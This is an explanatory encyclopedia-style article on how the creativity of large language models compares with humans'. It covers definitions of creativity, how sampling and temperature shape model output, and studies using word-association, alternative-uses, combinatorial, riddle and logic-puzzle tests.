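# Creativity limits of large language models compared with humans

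## What creativity means here and how a language model produces text

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Researchers have given these models the creativity tests that psychologists give people, shown their stories to readers who did not know who or what had written them, and set the models problems that no one had yet solved. The results conflict, partly because the models change every few months and partly because the word "creative" covers several different abilities.

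### Novelty and value

Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition, in which a creative product is both novel and valuable for its purpose. In the encyclopedia entry *Creativity*, Benedek (2026) prefers "effective" to "valuable" and counts a solution as effective if it suits the task or if people prize it.

The definition of creativity requires both novelty and value. With novelty alone, a string of random letters that nobody has typed before would count as creative. Kant allowed for "original nonsense" in a passage on artistic genius that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), scholars often cite as a forerunner of this definition. Value is not enough either, because an answer copied from the back of a textbook can be useful even though the copier contributed nothing to it.

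Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, argued that a measure of creativity should multiply originality and usefulness rather than add them. Someone who invents the wheel today has a very useful object with no originality, while someone who designs an airplane out of cinderblocks has a very original machine that cannot fly. Adding the scores would rate both inventors as highly creative, but multiplying them gives both a zero, which is surely right.

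Some authors add surprise as a further condition. Simonton borrowed it from patent law, under which an invention has to be new, useful and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field, and wrote the result as

C = N × U × S

with novelty, utility and surprise each running from 0 to 1. An idea with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 comes out at 0.25, level with one that has 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so two ideas can be equally creative in quite different ways. Surprise falls toward zero when ordinary expertise would have produced the idea anyway. Simonton's example is a pair of explanations for the same puzzling experiment on light, the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity. Their equations are equivalent, but the contraction patched up classical physics after the fact while Einstein dropped some of its central premises, and Simonton rates Einstein's idea the more creative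 for that reason. The condition bites on language models. A competent paragraph can be new word for word, and useful to its reader, and still be just what anyone versed in the subject would have expected.

Philosophers are less satisfied with the definition than psychologists are. A new method of torture may be ingenious but have no moral worth, so Paisley Livingston requires only that a product be effective for its intended end. The phrase "for its purpose" in the definition follows his proposal. Berys Gaut and others would also require agency. They would not call a snowflake creative, though it is new and beautiful, because no agent made it. If they are right, no test score could show that a program is creative, because that would depend on whether the program is an agent. Most studies that compare models with people set this dispute aside and judge the products.

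### New to whom, and on what scale

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Newton's calculus would count as psychologically creative even if Leibniz had reached it first, because Newton did not copy it.

The distinction is harder to apply to a machine. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, as Shakespeare did. Boden would give her full credit, unless an adult had steered the conversation and supplied the pieces of the comparison. That exception nearly always has to be considered with a language model, because its training text runs to trillions of words and may well include the play and several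 centuries of commentary on it. Before crediting a model with an idea, a researcher has to ask whether the idea was already in that text. Researchers use the term "contamination" for cases where the training text contains a test's own questions or answers.

Creative work also differs in scale, which Kaufman and Beghetto's Four-C model divides into four grades. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on machine creativity, illustrates them with examples. A child's experiments with Lego are mini-c. Little-c is everyday creativity, such as using a hand-held vacuum cleaner to get flies off the ceiling. Pro-c covers professionals who make new work without changing history, and Big-C covers work such as Darwin's theory of evolution and the printing press. Most laboratory tests measure little-c, because a volunteer can produce it on request in a few minutes.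 A high score on these tests is weak evidence about the higher grades.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorted creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a set of rules, as in a new sonnet or a new line of play in chess. Boden compared it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed.

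Transformational creativity changes the rules. As long as chemists took organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms, a ring-shaped molecule was impossible under their rules. Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene was a ring opened up a whole field of chemistry. Boden thought such changes were rare even in great careers, and that Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. There is no sharp border, because any change of rule, however slight, permits something that was not possible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is deep enough to count.

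In 2009 Boden expected combination to be the hardest of these for a computer, the reverse of what most people assume. A program could pair up stored ideas "till kingdom come", but it lacked the everyday and cultural knowledge that lets a person throw out the dull pairs. Training on so much text gives language models a very large stock of this knowledge. Many experiments since have tried to find out whether it also gives them the judgement to keep the good pairs.

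### Divergent thinking, convergent thinking and insight

Divergent thinking means producing many varied ideas from an open prompt. In a common exercise, people list uses for a brick, such as a paperweight or something to break a window with. Convergent thinking means narrowing many possibilities to one answer that fits all the constraints. For example, the word that goes with "broken", "clear" and "eye" is "glass".

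An insight problem also has a right answer, but people solve it by seeing it in a new way rather than by taking more steps of the same kind. In the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem, people must fix a candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table, using a book of matches and a box of tacks. Many try to tack the candle to the wall or glue it on with melted wax, and neither works. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. When the tacks lie beside the box instead of inside it, nearly everyone succeeds, because they no longer see the box as just a container.

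Ismayilzada and colleagues classify insight problems as convergent thinking because both end in a single answer. Simonton, following the psychologist David Perkins, instead separates problems that a person can solve methodically, such as working through the letters of an anagram, from true insight problems, which a person has to "sneak up on." This second distinction is more interesting for machines but less stable, because a program that tries enough alternatives may solve a puzzle that requires a change of viewpoint from a person.

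### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and takes 27 tokens, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Training starts with next-token prediction, in which the model repeatedly guesses the next token of a text from the tokens before it, across an enormous collection of writing. Besides grammar, this teaches the model other things, such as a little arithmetic when it learns to reliably complete "The square root of 4 is".

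A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and the model computes new probabilities, with 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your". This repeats until the answer ends. Even the most likely pair of words, "all the", comes up in only about a third of attempts (0.44 × 0.77), so the same prompt can produce many different answers.

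A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. Behind each probability is a raw score s(w) for the token w, and the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule for turning scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the four words above were the whole vocabulary, the formula would give these chances:

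| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 58% | 44% | 35% |
| the | 33% | 33% | 30% |
| your | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| that | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Low temperatures favor the expected word and high temperatures give unlikely words a better chance, but neither changes the order in which the model ranks them. Temperature therefore cannot lift a good unusual word above a bad unusual word that has a higher score. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) explains that sharply peaked probabilities lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. The Washington slides illustrate this with the opening "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most likely token gives "the capital of France", which lacks novelty, while drawing freely from the whole vocabulary gives "accordion Tuesday gravel", which lacks value, so neither meets the standard definition of creativity.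 A compromise is to draw only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90 percent of the probability. This gives a remark about the city's stunning architecture, which is sensible and not very surprising.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token, then use alignment training to adjust it to human preferences and instructions. Part of alignment training consists of showing the model hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with suitable responses. Training a finished model further on any chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning. Alignment training makes a model far more useful, but it may also make its output less varied. Ismayilzada and colleagues point to several studies in which training on human feedback was a main cause of this loss of variety.

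Two later developments, reasoning models and agents, matter for any comparison with people. A reasoning model learns to write out its working at length before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such models generate and compare several candidate answers as they work, which has brought large gains in mathematics, coding and science. This process resembles an old account of human creativity by the psychologist Donald Campbell, in which people vary their ideas more or less blindly and then keep the ones that look valuable. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as code and search, so it can test an idea instead of only describing it.

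### The judgement of 2024 and the choices behind it

The standard sceptical view of machine creativity comes from Ismayilzada and colleagues, who concluded that the latest models could largely produce creative poems, images and music, but struggled with creative problem-solving, abstract thinking and compositionality, the ability to combine known parts into new wholes. They also found that the output had limited diversity and originality, and tended to contain falsehoods and lose coherence over long stretches. In the evidence they gathered, models came close to people or beat them on divergent-thinking tests, but GPT-4 did poorly on word-grouping puzzles from a British quiz show that contain deliberate false leads. The best score on a well-known set of abstract grid puzzles was 49.5 percent, against a human-level mark of 85 percent.

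This judgement applied to the models of 2024, mainly GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Since then, reasoning models and agents have become common, and AI systems have found proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so the conclusions about problem solving are more out of date than the rest. The survey also left open whether good output came from a creative process or from strong memorization and blending of human work.

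Any such verdict depends on which people the models are compared with. To show the gap in poetry, Ismayilzada and colleagues print a GPT-4o love poem, full of stock phrases, beside a Richie Hofmann poem from the *New Yorker* that is built on the French distinction between the second of two and the second of many. The contrast is real, but it sets a routine machine product against a published poet's selected work, and most people could not have written Hofmann's poem either. Boden, borrowing a term from the computer scientist Seymour Papert, calls this mistake the "superhuman human fallacy", which means faulting a machine for failing to do what most humans can't do either. Average volunteers, the best volunteer in a sample, trained experts and teams of experts set different standards, and a model can meet one and fail another.

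The choice of model matters as much. Even the same reasoning model can do poorly in one study and well in another, because these models do better when they use more computing power on an answer.

Lay raters often disagree about what counts as creative, and even when they agree, their ratings do not match those of experts well. Many psychologists therefore use the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which a panel from the relevant field scores the work, with published authors judging stories and painters judging paintings. Automatic measures of how far apart two texts are in meaning are cheap to run, but they measure novelty and not value. Language models can also act as judges, though the studies in the 2024 survey found them unreliable. Experts can misjudge work too, especially transformational ideas, which break the rules the experts judge by. Boden gives the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis,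 whose contemporaries reviled him for claiming that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands, and van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime.

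## Standard creativity tests taken by people and models

### Ten unrelated words

In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten words that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses, and a computer scores the list instead of human judges. The words must be single English nouns, excluding names and technical terms.

The computer looks up each word in a word embedding, a table that gives every word a long list of numbers according to the company the word keeps in a huge collection of text. One can picture each list as an arrow. Words that turn up in similar surroundings have arrows pointing in similar directions, and the distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. The score is the mean distance among the first seven valid words, times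 100. Seven words make 21 pairs, so

DAT = (100/21) × Σ [1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)]

where the sum runs over the 21 pairs.

In the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, Jay Olson, the psychologist who developed the test, gives cat and dog as a close pair and cat and thimble as a distant one. A three-word example with invented distances shows how such pairs affect the score. Suppose cat and dog are 0.20 apart, cat and thimble 0.85, and dog and thimble 0.90. The mean is 0.65, so the score is 65. If hurricane replaces dog, and is 0.90 from cat and 0.95 from thimble, the mean rises to 0.90 and the score to 90. A single closely related pair can therefore lower the score a lot. Most real scores fall between 50 and 100.

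### Uses for a brick

In the Alternative Uses Task, test-takers list uses for a common object, such as a brick, and their answers receive four scores. Fluency is the number of answers, flexibility is the number of categories they fall into, originality is how rare or unusual they are, and elaboration is how much detail they give. Someone who answers "build a house, build a wall, hold down papers" scores three for fluency but only two for flexibility, because both building answers fall into one category. Holding down papers is the most original of the three, and adding that the brick should have a felt cover to protect the desk would raise the elaboration score. Human raters used to score the answers, but many researchers now use programs trained on human ratings.

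Fluency, the number of answers given, means little for a model, which writes as many as the prompt requests. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, dropped it from their test for that reason. Fluency also distorts other scores, since people who give more answers tend to score higher on originality. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, controlled for fluency and still found GPT-4 more original and elaborate than people on this task and two others.

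### A hundred thousand people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published comparison on the word task. It uses the scores of 100,000 English speakers who took the test on the test's website, half men and half women, spread evenly over five age groups. Each model got the same instructions 500 times, each time in a new conversation, and its answers were scored by the same rule.

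GPT-4 scored higher on average than the people did, and Gemini Pro's average was not significantly different from theirs. Vicuna, a much smaller open model, outscored some far larger ones. The team then extended the comparison to models released between January 2023 and June 2025, and several of these also beat the human average. None of them beat the average of the top half of people, and the gap was wider for the top quarter and widest for the top tenth.

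The models' shortfall against the top half of people is smaller than it sounds. People are in the top half because the one list they wrote scored well, while a model's score is the average of 500 lists, good and bad. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile of all people, and a model's typical list would have to reach that level to match it. The comparison does show that a typical list from these models scored lower than a good list from a person.

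Scores depended heavily on model settings. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, its score rose with each increase, reaching a mean of 85.6 at the highest, above 72 percent of the people. Telling GPT-4 to vary the etymology of its words also raised its score, while telling it to use opposites lowered it, because words such as "light" and "darkness" are close together in an embedding. Every model scored higher with the full instructions than when asked only for a list of ten words, so the models were responding to the demand for variety.

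An earlier experiment got a different result for temperature. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that more randomness raised the scores of other models but not of GPT-4, which outscored 96 percent of people when it always took the most likely next word. GPT-4 therefore outscored either 72 or 96 percent of people, depending on the set-up and the people tested. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the literature on divergent tests as contradictory and attributes this to differences in method.

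GPT-4 Turbo scored clearly lower than its predecessor, GPT-4, and used the word "ocean" in more than 90 percent of its lists. GPT-4 also repeated words often, using "microscope" in 70 percent of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent of theirs. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's changes to make GPT-4 Turbo cheaper to run also made it more repetitive, but they could not check this because the company does not publish the details of its models.

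The team also tried three writing tasks: haikus, film synopses and stories of up to 200 words. They scored these with a measure related to the word test, the average distance between the words of a text, using an embedding that takes the surrounding sentence into account. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all three tasks. Human writers scored higher than GPT-4 on haikus and synopses, and the comparison included no human stories. The human haikus came from a poetry website and the synopses from a film database, so their writers were probably more practised than the general public who took the word test.

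The human haiku strayed further than the models' did from nature, the form's traditional subject, which may be why they scored higher. If so, the measure rewarded people for departing from the form. The models' synopses scored higher than people's on a separate measure of how varied a text is, based on how poorly it compresses.

The paper came out in January 2026, but its main comparison covers models from 2023 and early 2024, and even its wider list stops in June 2025. It is best read as a good measurement of an earlier generation of models.

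### Fourteen models of early 2025

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave both tests to 14 models in February and March 2025. For the word task, they ran each model 100 times and converted the scores to percentiles among 8,907 people. For the uses task, they asked for 100 uses of each object, rated the answers with an automatic tool, and compared the results with those of 151 people. The table gives the average percentile for six of the models, where 50 is the average person.

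| Model | Unrelated words | Alternative uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 23 | 72 |

The two tests' rankings of these six models are closer to opposite than to identical, which suggests that the tests don't measure a single ability. The two models that did best on alternative uses, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, scored below the average person at naming unrelated words. One possible explanation from Haase and colleagues is that the uses task is more likely to have appeared in training data, because it is old and researchers have tried it on many chatbots.

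All 14 models beat the average person on the alternative uses test, but only 3 of their 1,061 responses (0.28 percent) reached the level of the top tenth of people. Haase and colleagues calculate from this that a person is about 36 times more likely than a model to produce an answer of that standard.

That ratio seems to be based on marks for whole lists of uses rather than single ideas, since most models have exactly 56 or 112 responses under the main prompt. A mark averaged over dozens of ideas is seldom extreme, because a long list includes many dull ideas that pull down the good ones. The ratio therefore shows that the models did not write consistently brilliant lists, but it does not measure how good the best idea in each list was, which is what someone using a model to brainstorm would care about.

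The evidence for a decline in models' creativity comes from the word task. An earlier study put GPT-4 at about the 83rd percentile in 2023, while Haase and colleagues put GPT-4o at the 43rd. But GPT-4o is a different model, and small changes in wording can shift a score by nearly as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged the 49th percentile when the prompt described the task without naming it and the 78th when the prompt named the Divergent Association Task. Scores also varied between attempts with the same model and prompt, and only Llama 3.3 stayed above the average person every time. A study that tests a model only once or a few times could therefore report an unrepresentative score.

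### Tests that models win

On some other tests, models scored higher on average than people. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of combinational creativity, Boden's term for joining known ideas, and results for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In the test, people and models receive pairs of things with no known connection and complete three kinds of task.

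In the association task, the answer is a chain of true statements connecting two things. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", a tribute to van Gogh, whose painting *The Starry Night* depicts the galaxy in its swirls. In the analogy task, the answer matches relations in two different fields and uses the match to invent something. A blue whale's skin hosts barnacles much as a mattress cover hosts dust mites, so Claude Fable 5 adapted the vacuum cleaner for whales and proposed a "whale groomer drone". In the blending task, the answer names an abstract pattern that two things share and builds a new concept on it. The table gives the share of valid answers from 75 online volunteers and the average share from 35 models.

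| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 22% | 59% |
| Analogy | 33% | 53% |
| Blending | 13% | 43% |

On each task, people scored lower on average than nearly every model. Much of the gap comes from validity. One false link invalidates a whole chain, which favors models with broad factual knowledge over volunteers who remember facts imperfectly. Items that volunteers skipped scored zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the facts, and a panel of three language models scored the analogies and blends. When the panel was unanimous, it agreed with human judges 75 percent of the time. The volunteers were ordinary adults, and the test's designers accept that scientists and artists might do better.

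The models had difficulty seeing what two things had in common. Given photosynthesis and bread, only one of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, found a pattern that fitted both. Claude Fable 5.1 offered a porous carbohydrate structure with air pockets made by living gas exchange, which describes bread but not a leaf. Once a model had a valid pattern, though, it described a coherent concept 97 percent of the time.

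Models also scored higher than people in a study by Dinu and colleagues, who gave 24 students and 24 models creative tasks in English, including coining words, finishing metaphors and renaming familiar things, as in "fur missiles" for angry small dogs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48, a small but statistically significant difference. The students were slightly better at finding harsher and milder names for the same thing.

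These results are weak evidence about people in general, because all 24 students were non-native speakers of English who took the test in a supervised classroom without digital help. The scoring tool relied on GPT-4 and measured elaboration by counting words. The best student scored 0.56, well above the average model. After reading the answers, Dinu and colleagues thought that the students were more inclined to break the rules of word formation and the models to apply them, which in Boden's terms is exploration.

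### Models of 2026

Newer models still tend to beat the average person at naming unrelated words, though by modest margins. In Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, the models averaged 81.1 and people 78.4. GPT-5.4 scored highest among the models and put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 35 models write 700 lists each. The models ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models scored higher, by about 1.5 points for each tenfold increase in size, but the gains shrank as the models grew, and a curve fitted the results better than a straight line. If the sizes in their equation are in billions, the fitted curve peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and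 then falls, though this may be due as much to the shape of the equation as to the models.

The same flattening appeared when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 real films, a task that may have been in some models' training data. The sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in this study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are outside estimates, but the pattern remained when Zhuo and colleagues excluded those companies' models. Their scores average all ten words instead of the first seven, so they are not exactly comparable with the other scores here. Olson has also suggested that there may be a plateau. The evidence from this test is at least consistent with one, but a plateau in scores does not necessarily mean that creativity has stopped improving.

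### Random words score higher still

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and ran the lists through the scoring program. None of the 15 models they tested, from 2022 to 2025, scored above the random lists at any temperature. The standard embedding tends to exaggerate the distance of rare words, but they used a newer one, so rare words probably don't fully explain the random lists' high scores. Most models also scored higher when the prompt told them to maximize the test score.

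This is consistent with the control condition in the 100,000-person study, where the models wrote the plain lists themselves and their choices of ordinary words were far from random. Together, the two results mean that models do follow the instruction to be varied, and that a program can score higher without following any instruction. The task is hard for people because one word brings related words to mind, so someone who has just written "cat" has to resist writing "dog". A random draw avoids this difficulty because it picks each word without regard to the others.

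The word task doesn't test appropriateness, which is half of the standard definition of creativity, because the words have no purpose to serve. Nakajima and colleagues tried to add it with a conditional version, which asks for ten nouns that are as different as possible from each other but still related to a cue word. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash offered fragmentation, diversity, harmony, coalition and six others. Novelty is the same average distance as before, and appropriateness is the average closeness of the words to the cue. A model's score is its novelty, provided its words are clearly more appropriate than random ones.

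All the models passed that check on 539 cues. The smaller, faster models generally scored higher, while the larger ones stayed closer to the cue and ranged less widely. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that size and alignment training push a model toward safe, predictable words, but they note that their results are only correlational.

The conditional test also has limits. Beating random words is easy, and once every model has done so, the ranking depends on novelty alone, so a model gains nothing by choosing words that fit the cue better. The human reference consists of 99 usable lists from 11 acquaintances of the researchers, all with at least a master's degree and nine of them native Dutch speakers. These lists are not enough to show whether models are more or less creative than people at this task, and Nakajima and colleagues do not try to answer that question.

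### Whether the scores carry over to machines

Psychologists trust a quick test when its scores correlate with something more important. That correlation is modest even for people. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues report that scores on the unrelated-words task correlate with scores on the alternative-uses task at about 0.32 to 0.51. The uses task correlates with people's reports of their own creative achievements at only about 0.17 to 0.22, and one analysis found almost no relation. A correlation of 0.2 means the test accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in those reports.

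None of this necessarily applies to a machine. Intelligence tests often ask people to repeat a string of digits because short-term memory limits how many they can recall, but the same exercise would reveal very little about a computer. Naming unrelated words may be a similarly poor test for machines. A short program that repeatedly adds the word farthest from those already on its list scores 94.1, well above the averages for people and models, yet nobody would call it creative.

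Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues therefore compared models' scores on the tests with their results on seven benchmarks covering creative writing, variety across repeated answers, combining ideas, and scientific ideas. They also measured how much of each link remained after controlling for general ability, because models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. On one popular ranking of creative writing, a model's place correlates at 0.87 with its score on a general exam of knowledge and reasoning, so any test that tracks general ability will appear to predict good writing.

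The unrelated-words task was the best predictor of creative writing, but no test predicted all four kinds of achievement. None predicted variety across repeated answers either, as one might guess from GPT-5.4's repeated use of "quasar". Each list in the unrelated-words task is scored separately, so a model can score well every time with nearly the same list.

The team also included a convergent test, the Remote Associates Test, which consists of three-word puzzles like "broken", "clear" and "eye". Its scores correlated with creative writing, but the correlation was no longer statistically significant once the team controlled for general ability.

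## Riddles and puzzles that need a change of viewpoint

Every item in the Remote Associates Test has one right answer, so researchers can score it without asking judges whether the answer is creative. The same is true of riddles and insight problems such as Duncker's candle. An unusual answer gets no credit unless it is correct.

A right answer does not show how the solver reached it. According to *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud over matchstick puzzles, a person may solve an insight problem without a moment of insight. With models, the bigger worry is that the answer was in the training text (contamination), because riddles circulate online with their answers. Researchers therefore change well-known puzzles so that the memorized answer is wrong, or look for puzzles that are unlikely to be in the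 training text.

### Riddles with the trick removed

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

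Another riddle and its altered version show the change of viewpoint more clearly. Two fathers and two sons go fishing, catch three fish and take one each. A father can also be a son, so the party can be a grandfather, his son and his grandson. Most people picture four anglers and get stuck. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four anglers and no change of viewpoint is needed.

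Nine models received each of the 60 texts ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults from Princeton University's participant pool each answered three real and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory check.

| Solver | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Real riddles recalled almost word for word |
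|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
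| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

On riddles altered to remove the trick, models still offered one in about half of their answers, compared with 11.6 percent for people. Looking for a trick that had been removed caused 90.8 percent of the models' errors on these riddles. People more often made the opposite mistake and overlooked a real trick.

To check whether the models remembered the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. All nine models could finish a well-known riddle whose answer is an echo. The models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were lower, at 0.76 times.

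Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it solved 86 percent of the altered ones and saw a trick in only about 3 percent of them. So a model can remember a riddle without repeating its answer. Fascendini and colleagues do not explain why this model differs from the others.

They also report that no model ran in thinking mode. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, which is awkward for a system that writes one token at a time and cannot go back. The result therefore describes the quick answers of models from 2024 to 2026, and doesn't show how the same models would do with time to check.

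The comparison on real riddles also favors the models, because Fascendini and colleagues discarded people's answers to riddles they already knew but could not do the same for models, which had probably read most of them. The gap between the models' 84.9 percent and people's 50.5 percent is therefore poor evidence that models are better at insight. People's score also depends on the marking. Only 36.7 percent of their answers matched the standard solution, and the figure rose to 50.5 percent when other valid answers counted. The line between a trick and a plain answer is not always sharp either. The answer key classes five of the 30 real riddles as having plain answers, including "a kitten" for something that looks and acts like a cat but is not one.

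Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models fail to look at what the question requires. Expecting a trick may still be reasonable, since nearly every text that looks like a riddle has one. But the human scores support Fascendini and colleagues, because people also meet mostly real riddles and still saw that the altered ones had no trick. Few users will ask how a cowboy can arrive on Friday and leave on Monday, however, so the altered riddles expose a weakness without showing how often it does harm.

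### Famous puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 famous logic puzzles until each had an obvious answer. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same color.

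The chameleons cannot all become one color, and the insight is to track the differences between the color counts. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons ended up one color, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference would be zero. Some pair of colors must therefore start with a difference divisible by 3, but the starting differences here are 2, 2 and 4.

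The edited puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can pair off and turn maroon, making all 47 the same color. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it used the remainder argument from the original puzzle and never mentioned the pairing.

GPT-4o solved 75.3 percent of the original puzzles and 19.6 percent of the easy ones. The reasoning model o3 fell much less, from 87.6 to 74.2 percent. To test whether the easy puzzles were hard in themselves, Malek and colleagues took 64 of them and changed the setting while keeping the logic, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the disguised version, with GPT-4o rising from 33 to 52 percent and o3 from 75 to 80 percent. The models could often do the easy reasoning, then, but the familiar wording led them to wrong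 answers. On this smaller set, o3 did slightly better on the easy puzzles than on the originals, where it scored 73 percent.

Reasoning helped less in *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 149 variations of 25 classic puzzles. o3 solved only 59.7 percent of them, against 29.5 percent for GPT-4o. There were 48 puzzles that o3 solved and GPT-4o didn't, and 3 that GPT-4o solved and o3 didn't, so the extra reasoning was nearly always an advantage where their results differed.

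Longer reasoning can lead a model back to the familiar answer. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, pairs of rabbits normally multiply month by month, but the version in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) has a pair that is "permanently infertile". A model without reasoning answered that the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed that the infertility was temporary, and gave the usual Fibonacci growth. This is a single example, but reasoning models scored higher on average in the two larger tests.

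### Japanese children's riddles

Altered riddles test whether a model can avoid using a trick it already knows, while unfamiliar riddles test whether it can find the trick itself. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a test called NazoNazo from 201 Japanese children's riddles, most of which rely on puns, numbers read aloud as words, or written characters split into parts.

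In a well-known punning riddle, the solver must name a *pan* that nobody can eat. *Pan* is Japanese for bread, so the obvious answers are kinds of inedible bread, such as moldy bread, plastic bread, or a picture of a loaf, but none of these is satisfying. To find the answer, *furaipan* (frying pan), the solver has to treat *pan* as a sound rather than a thing and look for other words that contain it.

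Mizumoto and colleagues gave 38 models from 2023 to 2025 one attempt at each riddle, with no access to search. On the 120 riddles that people also tried, the averages were:

| Solver | Riddles solved |
|---|---|
| 126 people | 52.9% |
| Reasoning models | 17.6% |
| Other models | 7.6% |

GPT-5, the newest model in the test, scored far higher than the other models and fell within the margin of error around the human average (46.6 to 59.2 percent). Newer models tended to score higher, but larger models did not. The models were told to give only the answer and were shown no examples. In a supplementary experiment, showing models a few riddles with the reasoning written out improved the scores of all four models tried, two of them significantly.

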